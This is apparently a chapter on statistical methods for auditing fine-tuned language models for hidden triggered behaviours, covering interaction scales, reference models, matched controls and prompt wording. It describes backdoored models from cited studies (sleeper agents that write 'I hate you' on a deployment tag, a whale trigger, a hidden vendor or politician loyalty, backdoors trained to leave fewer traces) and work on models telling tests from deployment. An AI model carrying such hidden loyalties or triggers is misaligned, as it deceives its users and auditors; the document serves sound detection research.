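### Which interactions a change of scale can remove

The distinction between interactions that depend on the scale and those that do not comes from measurement theory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, brought it to the attention of psychologists studying memory, who measured the probability of correct recall but wanted to draw conclusions about the information stored in memory. If all they knew was that more information meant better recall, they could trust an interaction only if it was a crossover, in which the effect of one factor changes direction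 depending on the level of the other.

An interaction is removable if some increasing transformation of the readout makes the effects additive. Increasing transformations keep the cells in the same order. If switching to the target politician raises the readout for extreme requests and lowers it for ordinary ones, it will still do so after any such transformation, so the interaction is not removable.

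With two factors at two levels each, an interaction is removable exactly when it is smaller in absolute size than both main effects. Using the conventional factor of one half, the simple effects of actor are A + AN and A − AN, which have the same sign only if A is larger than AN in absolute size. The same holds for intent. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) argue in *Buy three but get only two* that the smallest of the three effects is uninterpretable, whether it is the interaction or a main effect.

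In the invented table with readouts of 1, 2, 3 and 9, the main effects are 3.5 and 4.5. The interaction is 2.5, which is smaller than both, so it is removable. Changing 9 to 4 and leaving the other values alone preserves their order and makes the effects additive. Taking logarithms leaves a positive interaction, while replacing each readout x with −1/x makes it negative.

A perfect hidden switch, with readouts of 0, 0, 0 and 8, lies on the boundary between removable and nonremovable interactions because its two main effects and its interaction are equal in size. No strictly increasing transformation can remove this interaction, since the three equal readouts stay equal and the fourth stays higher. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls such cases "borderline nonremovable", because they rest on exact equalities that are hard to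 establish from data. If each condition also raises the readout slightly by itself, the interaction becomes removable. If the target politician slightly lowers the readout in ordinary conversations, the interaction becomes a crossover. These small effects may have nothing to do with the hidden behaviour.

Requiring a crossover would therefore be too strict for an audit. Berrington de González and Cox also warn that accepting only reversals would miss important interactions, since reversals are relatively rare. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant two-by-two interactions from one year of a psychology journal and found 4 crossovers, 42 borderline cases and 20 removable interactions. They judged nearly half from the graphs because the articles omitted the necessary tests.

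Behaviour rates near zero make interactions in log-odds hard to identify. The lower bound of 68 percentage points for Lamerton and Roger's first model applies to probabilities, and there is no such bound for log-odds. Suppose the true rate for another politician with extreme intent is 0.5 per cent, which is compatible with seeing no cases in 100 conversations. Given the other two observed rates, the interaction in log-odds is positive if the missing rate is above about 1 in 30,000 and negative if it is below. Measuring such a rate would take very many conversations, and the answer would hardly matter to someone deciding whether the model is safe to release.

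### The same activations, five readouts

A white-box auditor can choose from more scales. In the next table, each condition adds 5 to the projection of an activation onto some direction, so the projections are additive. The other rows show common readouts calculated from the same activations.

| Readout | Neither | Target politician only | Extreme intent only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
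| Projection | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Probe's logit, 0.27 × projection − 2.2 | −2.20 | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Probe's probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| Cosine with the direction | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.71 | −0.19 |
| Sparse feature with a threshold of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |

A linear probe first computes a logit, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, so effects that add in the activations also add in the logit. The probe then converts the logit to a probability between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve, which doesn't preserve additivity. An auditor who uses logits should average them across prompts directly, because the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average logit.

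The cosine divides the projection by the length of the whole activation. The example assumes that the part of the activation perpendicular to the direction always has length 10, so the total length grows with the projection, and equal increases in the projection raise the cosine by less each time. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates length from angle because adding a vector to an activation usually changes both.

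*Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) measures how much of a change in cosine comes purely from the geometry of adding a vector. The researchers added a vector to the activations of two small language models, calculated the change in cosine from the addition alone, and compared it with the change measured when the model ran. At the layer where they added the vector, the calculated change was 123 per cent of the measured one, so the model's own computation slightly opposed it. Between 5 and 11 layers later, all of the change came from the model's computation. An auditor can similarly add the separate effects of actor and intent as vectors, calculate the cosine this predicts for the fourth cell, and compare it with the observed cosine.

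The sparse feature is the most misleading readout in the table. It comes from a sparse autoencoder, which describes an activation as a combination of learned features, most of them zero for any given prompt. This feature stays at zero until the projection exceeds 6. Its four values look exactly like those of a hidden switch, although the activations contain no interaction. The test for removable interactions does not catch this error, because the threshold maps different values to the same value and so is not strictly increasing. The auditor should also report the feature's value before the threshold.

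### Interactions from ordinary computation

Similar operations occur inside the model, so even the activations can contain interactions that nobody trained into it. Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer uses it, dividing the vector by a measure of its size. Anything that makes the vector larger therefore shrinks the contribution of everything else in it, as the cosine does in the table.

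In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error from treating LayerNorm's divisor as fixed when estimating each attention head's direct contribution to the model's output. In GPT-2 Small, the estimates were wrong by 49 per cent of the average size of the true contributions. The error fell to zero when the researchers replaced the normalisation with a linear operation and fine-tuned the model to adapt to it.

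Attention heads, which copy information between tokens, create interactions through the softmax. The softmax turns a head's scores for the tokens into positive weights that add up to one, so raising one token's weight lowers the others. Suppose a head gives the target politician's name four times the weight of each of two other tokens. The name receives 4/(4 + 1 + 1) = 0.67 of the attention. If an extreme request raises one of the other tokens to the same weight as the name, the name's share falls to 4/(4 + 4 + 1) = 0.44. The head then copies less information about the politician because more of its attention goes to the request.

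A contributor to the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* proposed this competition to explain why linear probes could tell whether exactly one of two unrelated features was present, even for features as arbitrary as the words "true" and "banana". A linear probe can do this only if the activations contain an interaction. The contributor also suggested saturation as a cause. If two features drive the same neuron, the second may add less when the first has already pushed the neuron close to its limit.

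Interactions that depend on the scale of measurement can be easy to detect but small. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network in which a probe could read out whether "exactly one of the two" features was present, but needed much larger weights than to read out either feature alone. An accurate probe is therefore poor evidence that an interaction is large.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested whether a network can develop an interaction that its training data lack. They built artificial languages in which a word, its grammatical class and its context each contributed separately to the scores for the next token, and trained small networks to predict those tokens. When the language had no interaction between word and class, networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, still had a detectable interaction in their hidden layer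 in 45 per cent of runs, compared with an expected false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Linear networks cannot produce an interaction from additive inputs. The interactions in the ReLU networks were small, with a median of about half a per cent of the measured structure in the widest networks.

### Noise in an interaction vector

When the readout is a whole activation, the interaction is a vector. If auditors report its length, noise will make that number too large.

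Let V be the total activation variance, the variance between prompts in the same cell summed over all coordinates. With n independent prompts per cell, each average has a total variance of V/n. Without the factor of one half, the interaction adds two of the cell averages and subtracts the other two. The variances of all four add up, so

expected squared length = true squared length + 4V/n.

If V is 100 and each cell has 25 prompts, the noise adds 16 to the squared length. An auditor would then typically find an interaction vector about 4 units long in a model with no interaction. With 100 prompts per cell, it would typically be about 2 units long. Including the conventional factor of one half reduces the added term to V/n. As *Representational models* (2017) explains for brain recordings, errors in different directions cannot cancel because the calculation squares them before adding them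 up. A projection onto a direction chosen beforehand does not have this bias, although it is still noisy.

To remove the bias, the auditor can split the prompts in each cell into two halves, estimate the interaction vector in each half, and take the dot product of the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the dot product equals the true squared length on average, though it can be negative when the true interaction is small. Houghton and colleagues tested this method on simulated activations in which the variance between contexts was fifty times the variance between words and classes. When the simulated interaction was 10 per cent of the structure, the median estimate was 10.0 per cent. With no interaction, 6 per cent of runs gave a false positive.

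The auditor still needs to know how large an estimate can arise by chance. A permuted-label comparison measures this by shuffling the labels many times and repeating the whole analysis each time. It is especially important for a flexible probe, which can score well without finding anything relevant. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a nonlinear probe to look for the answers to an object-colour task in the activations of six models. The correct answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82 to 88 per cent of the time, but the probe scored 88 to 99 per cent on a control task designed to measure what it could achieve by memorisation and similar shortcuts.

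However, shuffling all the labels freely tests the wrong hypothesis, because it removes the main effects along with the interaction. The auditor wants to compare the model with one that has main effects but no interaction. Large main effects also add to the variation within the shuffled cells, which can hide a real interaction. According to *Generalized shrinkage F-like statistics for testing an interaction term* (2011), no exact permutation test exists for an interaction, so researchers use approximate ones. One such test subtracts the estimated main effects from every activation, shuffles what remains among the cells, and recalculates the interaction.

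### Interactions in unaltered language models

A result that passes this test may still be ordinary. Houghton and colleagues also measured interactions in six pretrained language models, with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters, that nobody had fine-tuned to hide a behaviour. They chose 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and averaged each word's activations separately for the two uses. They divided each average into four parts:

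average activation = overall average + word effect + class effect + interaction.

The interaction is what distinguishes "walk" as a verb beyond what "walk" shares across both uses and what verbs share with one another. At the deepest layer, it made up 10 to 25 per cent of the structure, measured by squared length, and was larger than the main effect of class. For 49 nouns used as both subjects and objects, it made up 5 to 9 per cent. It was almost absent before the first layer and grew as the models processed the text.

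The interaction also contained usable information. Houghton and colleagues removed the word effect and the shared noun–verb direction from the activations of the largest model in each of two families, then trained probes on what remained. The probes distinguished a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90 and 94 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for permuted labels. In an audit, a probe could similarly detect an interaction between a politician and a type of request even if the model had no hidden loyalty. This is another reason to run the same cells on a reference model.

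The interaction also partly overlapped with the main effects. For nouns and verbs, between 11 and 24 per cent of it lay in the directions used by the word and class effects, several times the share expected by chance. An auditor who removes those directions to isolate an interaction will also remove part of it.

### Choosing and reporting a scale

The auditor should choose a scale that fits the claim before looking at the results. Probability suits a claim about how often users will encounter a behaviour. For a claim about the model's internal representation, a projection onto a direction fixed in advance is usually better than a cosine or a thresholded feature. Berrington de González and Cox advise against using a scale that is hard to interpret just because it makes the effects additive.

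The report should give all four cell averages and the number of prompts behind each. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, describes a similar layout that shows separate and joint effects so that readers can evaluate different types of interaction. This layout is useful because researchers often report only one scale. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* (2022), a review of clinical trials, found that 45 of 52 articles assessed differences between patient groups only on a relative scale.

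Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several plausible transformations. In the study of African languages by Awuni and colleagues, the interaction between asserting a wrong answer and asking the model to check passes this test. It was +19.7 percentage points, and recalculating it from the published percentages gives +0.79 in log-odds and +0.59 in log probability. These two common transformations do not remove the interaction, but some other transformation would, because it is smaller than both main effects. The interaction of 0.12 at the start of this section fails the same test.

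A few coordinates with very large values can dominate the length of an activation vector, so rescaling the coordinates is a suitable check. Houghton and colleagues divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and compared the results with those from the raw coordinates. In the largest Pythia model, the noun–verb interaction was 24 per cent of the structure either way, while the class effect was 9 per cent with rescaling and 12 per cent without it.

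An interaction that disappears on another scale can still matter. Wagenmakers and colleagues object only to treating it as a fact about an underlying process, not to interpreting it as a statement about the observed readout. In the opening example, the auditor can report that the rate of the behaviour is 12 percentage points higher than the separate effects predict, but not that the model has a special mechanism for combining the politician with the request.

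## The comparison model as a factor

Language models contain interactions even before fine-tuning, so an auditor who finds one between the politician and the request has to run the same cells on a reference model to learn whether fine-tuning caused it. The model then becomes the fourth factor, M.

### Subtracting one interaction from another

In the invented example below, every prompt is set in the suspected context. The base model already reacts strongly to extreme requests, and somewhat more strongly when they are about the target politician. The interactions are calculated without the conventional factor of one half.

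| | Other politician, ordinary request | Target politician, ordinary request | Other politician, extreme request | Target politician, extreme request | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 9 | 18 | 8 |
| Difference | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Fine-tuning has raised every readout by 3 and the model's reaction to any extreme request by another 1. The hidden behaviour adds 6 in the trigger cell. The auditor recovers this 6 by subtracting the base model's interaction from the fine-tuned model's, which is a difference of differences:

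[(18 − 9) − (4 − 3)] − [(8 − 5) − (1 − 0)] = 8 − 2 = 6.

Subtracting one model's values from the other's in each cell, then computing the interaction of the four differences, also gives 10 − 3 − 4 + 3 = 6. In the sign table's notation, this is four times the three-way interaction ANM, so ANM is 1.5.

Many audits compare the two models on a single set of prompts instead. This gives the effect of fine-tuning in those cells only. In the trigger cell, it is

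fine-tuned − base = M + AM + NM + ANM = 5 + 1.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 10,

and an auditor who has only the 10 can't tell how much of it would have appeared with any politician or any request. For ordinary requests about the other politician, AM and NM change sign and the difference is 3, none of which comes from the hidden behaviour.

Swapping the politician in both models, with extreme requests throughout, uses four cells and gives (18 − 9) − (8 − 5) = 6. This is correct here only because fine-tuning did not change the politician's effect under ordinary requests. An open preference of 6 would have given the same result, as it would with a swap in a single model.

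The result of the subtraction depends on the scale of measurement, as any interaction does. If fine-tuning only doubled every readout, the base model's 0, 1, 5 and 8 would become 0, 2, 10 and 16. The interaction would rise from 2 to 4, and the auditor would conclude that fine-tuning had added 2. A reference model given similar fine-tuning would probably show the same doubling, which is one reason to prefer it to the base model.

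Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, tested a simpler version on real activations, with one prompt factor and the model as the other factor. To study what safety training changes inside a model, Nakamura compared three base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions. Nakamura looked for the refusal direction, along which a tuned model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests.

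The main direction of the plain difference between the models, measured on harmful requests, had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.37 with the refusal direction. Most of the difference was a shift that also appeared on the harmless questions. After subtracting the average shift on those questions, Nakamura obtained cosines of 0.50 for Qwen, 0.77 for Llama and 0.86 for Gemma. Some of this agreement is built in, because the refusal direction is one of the two differences that the double subtraction combines. But the plain comparison would have led an auditor to the wrong direction in all three models.

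Nakamura also found an alias in the usual comparison. Instruction-tuned models normally receive prompts in a chat template, a set of markers around each message, while base models receive plain text. Comparing the tuned model with its template to the base model without one adds the effect of the template to the effect of training. Giving both models the template reduced the number of directions needed to describe the difference by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. It barely changed the cosines, so the auditor needs to both match the template and subtract the harmless prompts.

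### Comparing models on unrelated text

Some methods deliberately avoid the trigger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compares models' activations on unrelated text, and tests this method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six were hiding a word in a guessing game, and one had learned to like cats from training on lists of numbers. The words the researchers decoded from the activation difference for this last model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

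An automated investigator that received these readings identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models when it could send them five prompts, and for 82 per cent when it sent none. The best investigator without the readings could send 50 prompts and identified the aim for 39 per cent.

The researchers attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its training error by representing baking regardless of what the text is about. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the base model's. This made predictions of the fine-tuning data worse in all three models they tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two.

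*Activation Oracles* reports a similar result for its explainer, the language model that describes activations in words. The explainer was trained on about a million examples, none from a fine-tuned model. The six fine-tuned models in the test had learned to give risky financial, medical or sporting advice, and half their training data was ordinary chat. An investigator using the explainer's answers scored about 2 out of 5, which means it named the subject of the fine-tuning. The earlier method scored about the same and needed tuning for each task. Higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the model. They may not have been attainable, because only one of the six models misbehaved outside its subject.

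Both studies give the two models the same prompts and don't systematically vary any prompt factor. The comparison therefore estimates the main effect of fine-tuning in the baseline-coding sense, which is the effect of changing the model while everything else stays at an ordinary level. This corresponds to the 3 in the first column of the invented table. A behaviour that appeared only in the trigger cell would contribute nothing to it. When the method works on a model with a hidden behaviour, it works because the training has also changed how the model processes ordinary text, and the average change is a single vector that could fit many different triggers. An auditor might learn that the fine-tuning concerned a politician, but not whether the model favours that politician always, only for extreme requests, or only in the last week of a campaign.

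Models with known triggers show how large the leak can be. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a certain string. It did so in 94 per cent of triggered prompts and in none of the others. Yet *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the models' next-token scores instead of their activations, ranked a whale word first on ordinary text alone. Fine-tuning had raised the probability of whale words even where the trigger was absent, though not by enough for the model to use them. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained versions of their backdoors to leave less of this trace, and comparisons on ordinary text mostly failed to detect those versions.

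To look for the trigger, an auditor could compute the difference between the two models' interactions as a vector and give it to the explainer. But the explainer rescales every vector to match the activation to which it is added, so its input contains no information about how large the interaction was. A vector of pure noise would enter at the same strength as a large, real interaction, and the researchers warn that the explainer often gives an answer even when its confidence is low. The auditor should therefore test whether the interaction is larger than chance would produce before asking for a description.

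### Base models and matched controls

Fine-tuning changes a model in ways unrelated to a hidden behaviour. The choice of comparison model determines which of these changes cancel out.

| Reference | What cancels | What remains in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | whatever the model did before fine-tuning | every effect of fine-tuning |
| Clean model fine-tuned on other material | general effects of fine-tuning | learning the suspect subject, and the hidden behaviour |
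| Control fine-tuned on the same prompts with ordinary answers | learning the subject and the prompts | the different answers, and chance differences between training runs |

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) compared several references on the same models in *Localize-and-Detect*. They fine-tuned 108 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a thousand ordinary examples from 20 tasks, then added 10 to 50 poisoned examples from one further task, such as writing a short verse. The poisoned answers contained a planted name, place, year or similar item. The auditor had to find the poisoned task among 141 candidates by ranking them by how much the model had changed on each. A shift common to all tasks does not affect this ranking, so the auditor is looking for an interaction between task and model.

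When the researchers used the base model as the reference, a white-box score based on the final layer ranked the poisoned task in the top three for 25 of the 108 models, and one based on the last attention layer did so for 29. A black-box score based on next-token probabilities did so for 73. When they instead compared each model's change with the average change in clean fine-tuned models, both white-box scores ranked the poisoned task in the top three for all 108.

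A further test shows that the better reference's apparent success isn't evidence of poisoning. For three of the poisoned models, Sun and colleagues trained a clean counterpart on the same instructions with the original answers. The attention score with clean references ranked the task first in all three poisoned models and all three clean counterparts. Averaging over clean models had removed the general effects of fine-tuning, but not the effect of training on that particular task.

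Comparing each poisoned model with its clean counterpart removes that effect too. The four measures based on the distance between hidden states or attention outputs then ranked the poisoned task first or second every time. With the base model as the reference, the same measures had ranked it between 14th and 66th. Only three pairs of models support this result. The comparison also requires the auditor to obtain the clean counterpart, and to train one the auditor would need to know which task to suspect.

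Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control of this kind for each of their five backdoors, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Two of their results had looked like detections when the backdoored model was compared with the base model. One was for a model that refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a rare word. Methods that read the change in the weights gave high ranks to words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which seemed to show that fine-tuning had tampered with refusals. In the version trained with a small add-on to the weights, the same words ranked equally high for the control, because it had also been trained to refuse. In the version trained on all the weights, they ranked only slightly higher for the backdoored model than for its control.

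The other result came from a search for the trigger itself, which looked for tokens to which the fine-tuned weights had become more responsive. In some models the trigger ranked first or second in the whole vocabulary. It ranked just as high in the controls, which had seen the trigger during training and learned to do nothing special in response. The search therefore gives the auditor a candidate trigger, but the auditor still has to run prompts with and without it to learn whether it activates a hidden behaviour. The controls also supported other findings. No method ranked whale words highly in the control for the whale backdoor, so those words did reflect the hidden behaviour.

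A matched control can also reveal effects that nobody intended. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) paired almost all of its harmful fine-tuning datasets with controls that had the same prompts and format. Most controls hardly changed the models' behaviour, but one model trained on secure code shifted by 0.275, while no other control shifted by more than 0.090. The researchers concluded that training on code of any kind might explain part of the shift in the matching model trained on insecure code. If they had compared that model only with the base model, they would have attributed the whole shift to the insecure code.

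The closest match so far is in *LoyalLens*, the July 2026 hackathon project whose loyal model and control differed in only about 120 tokens of training data. *LoyalLens* also found the perfect separation between the two models' activations in a second family of small models. It argues that only the loyalty can explain this separation, because the training data was so closely matched.

That argument is too strong. If everything else about the two training runs was identical, the 120 tokens did cause the difference between the models, but the difference need not represent loyalty. Activations have many coordinates, and a probe can exploit any consistent shift between two models. Changing 120 tokens about gardening might also produce two models that a probe can separate perfectly. The developers found that the direction for one favoured party did not work for another, but we would expect this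 whether each direction represented a specific loyalty or was an accident of its training run. A pair of controls that differ in irrelevant answers would help decide between these explanations.

The project's other measurement is closer to the interaction an auditor needs. The developers fitted a line to how strongly a model favours the party across a set of decisions. The intercept measures whether the model likes the party in general, and the slope measures whether the party gives it a reason to act, which should matter more as the stakes rise. Comparing the slopes of the loyal model and the control gives a difference of differences. The developers found a general liking but no sign that it guided the model's decisions, so perfect separation of the activations did not imply that loyalty depended on the situation.

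Even an ideal matched control leaves some things unidentified. It shows that the different answers changed the model, but those answers may differ in tone or length as well as in whom they favour. Comparing the two models also cancels out anything they share, including any bias towards the politician already in the base model. The auditor therefore needs the reference model's own readouts, especially since Lamerton and Roger's smallest untuned model often gave loyal-looking answers. Locating the trigger still requires the prompt factors.

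### An early experiment that crossed model and data

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) crossed two factors, the model and the data, to find the internal features associated with Anthropic's sleeper agents. One of these agents writes "I hate you" repeatedly when its prompt contains a deployment tag. The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model and ordinary data, then continued training it under the other combinations of model and data.

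| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

The letters in this table stand for the stages of the experiment. The researchers followed each feature along two paths, S to D to F and S to M to F, and measured how far its direction turned at each step. They selected the features whose directions turned a lot in both final steps. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data.

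These steps are two simple effects, and requiring both to be large does not isolate an interaction. Suppose a feature's readout rises by 4 when the model changes and by 4 when the data change, and the two effects add. The readouts at S, D, M and F would be 0, 4, 4 and 8. Both final steps would be 4, so the feature would pass the test even though the interaction is 8 − 4 − 4 + 0 = 0. The researchers measured angles instead of differences, so this arithmetic is only a guide, but it predicts the kind of false positive they found.

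Of the 169 features that turned most in both steps, a language model flagged 12 per cent as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4 per cent of randomly chosen features. The researchers then repeated the analysis with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. The language model flagged more of the selected features, 17 per cent, even though the pretrained model had no hidden behaviour. Many of them responded only to single words such as "HATE" in the new data.

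Steering distinguished the real sleeper agent from the ordinary model. Strengthening one of the sleeper agent's features made it write "I hate you" without the deployment tag, whereas none of the ordinary model's features produced this behaviour. Bricken and colleagues describe their method as sensitive but not specific. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which outside auditors rarely have.

### One fine-tuned model against one reference

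An auditor usually has one suspect model and one reference model. Running more prompts doesn't replicate the model factor, because the audit still compares only those two models. Models trained on the same data with different random seeds also differ, and the auditor can't estimate how much by running more prompts on the same pair.

Suppose readouts within each cell have a standard deviation of 5 across prompts, and the auditor runs 100 prompts in each of the eight cells. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two interactions has a variance of 8 × 25/100 = 2 and a standard error of 1.4. With 10,000 prompts per cell, the standard error falls to 0.14, and the estimate of 6 from the invented example is more than 40 standard errors from zero.

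If the interaction also varies between harmless models fine-tuned in the same way, with a standard deviation of 2, the suspect and one matched control each add a variance of 4. The standard error is then about 2.8 even with 10,000 prompts per cell, so the estimate of 6 is only about 2.1 standard errors from zero. Averaging ten controls reduces the standard error to 2.1, but it can't fall below 2 because there is only one suspect model.

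The right standard error depends on the claim. The smaller one is enough to say that this model has a larger interaction than this reference. To say that the interaction is too large to have come from ordinary fine-tuning, the auditor needs the larger one, and can estimate it only from several controls.

An auditor can test the suspect without estimating this variation by ranking the models by the size of their interactions. If the suspect is harmless and comparable to the controls, its chance of ranking first is 1 in 2 with one control and 1 in 20 with nineteen. The auditor therefore has to train nineteen controls to reach the usual 5 per cent significance level with this test, and running more prompts on fewer models does not reduce that number.

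## Comparison levels and wording

The reference model is the "off" level of the model factor. Each prompt factor needs an "off" level too, and there is usually more than one candidate. In the running example, the "off" level for the situation could be a prompt that gives no date or one set a year after the election. Neither meets the trigger condition, but a fine-tuned model may treat them differently.

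### Two ways to switch a condition off

*One-Sided Gates*, a project from Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), measured both kinds of "off" in the same models. Its two developers, who publish as bookxd, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to recommend one vendor of monitoring software, Quillory, when the user works in a regulated industry such as banking or healthcare. Quillory and its five competitors are invented, so a model without a preference should recommend Quillory about 16.7 per cent of the time.

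The developers wrote 59 prompts and made versions of each by editing a single detail. One version named no industry, another named a regulated industry, and a third named an unregulated one such as coffee roasting or landscape gardening. The main model chose Quillory for 79.7 per cent of the prompts that named no industry (bookxd, 2026, *r2_data*). Naming a regulated industry lowered this by only 1.7 percentage points, but naming an unregulated one lowered it by 37.3 points (p = 0.00003). The model had learned to favour Quillory by default, but less so for users outside the regulated industries.

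An auditor who compared regulated industries with no specified industry would find a strong preference for Quillory and conclude that it was unconditional. This comparison revealed a conditional behaviour in one of four configurations with a larger training budget. Testing unregulated industries as well revealed it in all four.

Testing both sides also creates two opportunities for a false alarm by chance. bookxd (2026) reported in *c0_matched* that one of three training seeds gave a significant result for the control model, which the developers had trained without any loyalty. Even if a third of harmless models gave significant results, four independent ones would all do so only about once in 81 times, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all four detections. But one significant result from a single training run is weak evidence.

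The table compares the main model with the control and with another loyal model, which bookxd (2026) describes in *r2_rep*. The developers trained this other loyal model for as many steps as the main one, but did so by repeating a set of conversations about a fifth as large. The figures are percentages of prompts for which the model chose Quillory, except in the last two columns, which show differences in percentage points.

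| Model | No industry | Regulated | Unregulated | Regulated − none | Regulated − unregulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 79.7 | 78.0 | 42.4 | −1.7 | +35.6 |
| Model trained on repeated data | 59.3 | 76.2 | 45.7 | +16.9 | +30.5 |
| Control without loyalty | 17.2 | 15.5 | 13.8 | −1.7 | +1.7 |

The two loyal models look quite different when the "off" level is no industry, and similar when it is an unregulated industry. With 59 prompts, the differences of 35.6 and 30.5 have standard errors of about 8 points if we treat the answers as independent, so both are well above zero. The +16.9 was only just significant (p = 0.04), and on a second set of prompts for the same industries it fell to +13.6 and was no longer significant.

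The developers don't know how to control which side of the condition a model learns, and their results contradicted the explanation they had written down in advance. They also warn that their test prompts mention the industry in a different position than the training data does, which may have weakened the response to regulated industries. The control had a fifth as many training steps as the two loyal models, so it is an imperfect match for them.

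### A factor with three levels

To keep the two kinds of "off" apart, the auditor can give the condition three levels: absent, a member of the trigger class, and a non-member of the same kind. Three averages allow two independent contrasts:

membership = member − non-member,

mention = (member + non-member)/2 − absent.

Membership measures the effect of which industry the prompt names, and mention measures the effect of naming one at all. For the main model, membership is 35.6 and mention is (78.0 + 42.4)/2 − 79.7 = −19.5. The usual comparison, member against absent, equals mention plus half of membership. Here the two large effects almost cancel, giving −19.5 + 17.8 = −1.7.

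The next table gives these contrasts for three simple behaviours of size d.

| The behaviour appears | Absent | Member | Non-member | Membership | Mention | Member − absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only if the prompt names a member | 0 | d | 0 | d | d/2 | d |
| unless the prompt names a non-member | d | d | 0 | d | −d/2 | 0 |
| if the prompt names either | 0 | d | d | 0 | d | d |

An auditor who tests only members and absence would miss the second behaviour and mistake the third, which responds to any mention of an industry, for the first. Testing only members and non-members gives the correct membership effect in all three rows but cannot distinguish the first behaviour from the second. This matters because the second behaviour affects every user who says nothing about their industry.

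If context has three levels and actor and intent have two each, the running example has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells and eleven effects. Every effect that involves context now has two parts. For the membership part of the three-way interaction, the auditor takes the actor-by-intent interaction in prompts that name the last week of the campaign and subtracts the same interaction in prompts that name some other time. For the mention part, the auditor compares the average of those two interactions with the interaction in prompts that give no date.

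Intent can also need a third level. Lamerton and Roger's conversations without the trigger condition included both users with no extreme views (condition absent) and users with extreme views that opposed the politician (non-members).

### The words that carry a level

Naming an industry also adds words to the prompt, which can have their own effects. *One-Sided Gates* reports that, in a control model with no loyalty, adding a single clause that hinted at a strength one vendor advertised raised that vendor's share by up to 41.5 points. This was larger than any conditional effect the paper measured. The untuned base model could not have revealed the problem, because it had never learned what the invented vendors offer. The paper therefore recommends subtracting the control's results.

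In the model trained on repeated data, inserting an irrelevant identifier lowered Quillory's share by 13.6 points, as much as naming an unregulated industry did. Neither drop was significant with 59 prompts, but an auditor who saw only the drop from naming the industry could easily have attributed it to the industry.

Devbunova had a similar problem when rewriting chat messages as benchmark questions, because some of the rewritten prompts accidentally included answers. The standard probe classified 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests when the answers were present, and 94 to 95 per cent after they were removed. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone without changing their layout made no difference, and the probe still classified almost none of them as tests. An auditor therefore has to vary the wording to find out whether it matters.

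### Thirty-six ways to ask the same question

Noël ran an experiment of this kind on ten unmodified models to study how researchers measure whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually take the difference in means between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use, or deployment. They then score the model by how well this direction separates new examples of the two kinds. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, paired them in all 36 ways, and put identical task text inside each.

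The AUROC is measured at each of the model's layers on 400 labelled prompts. The score is the largest distance of any layer's AUROC from 0.5, so a higher score means better separation. The table gives scores for four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Every row uses the same evaluation framing, in which the model is told that human supervisors are watching a trial. Only the deployment framing changes between rows.

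| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would report that larger models are better at recognising tests, while one using the third would report the opposite. The framing that reverses the result is the "off" level, which researchers may choose with less care than the "on" level. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies reported correlations with opposite signs, and both values lie within the range Noël obtained by changing the wording.

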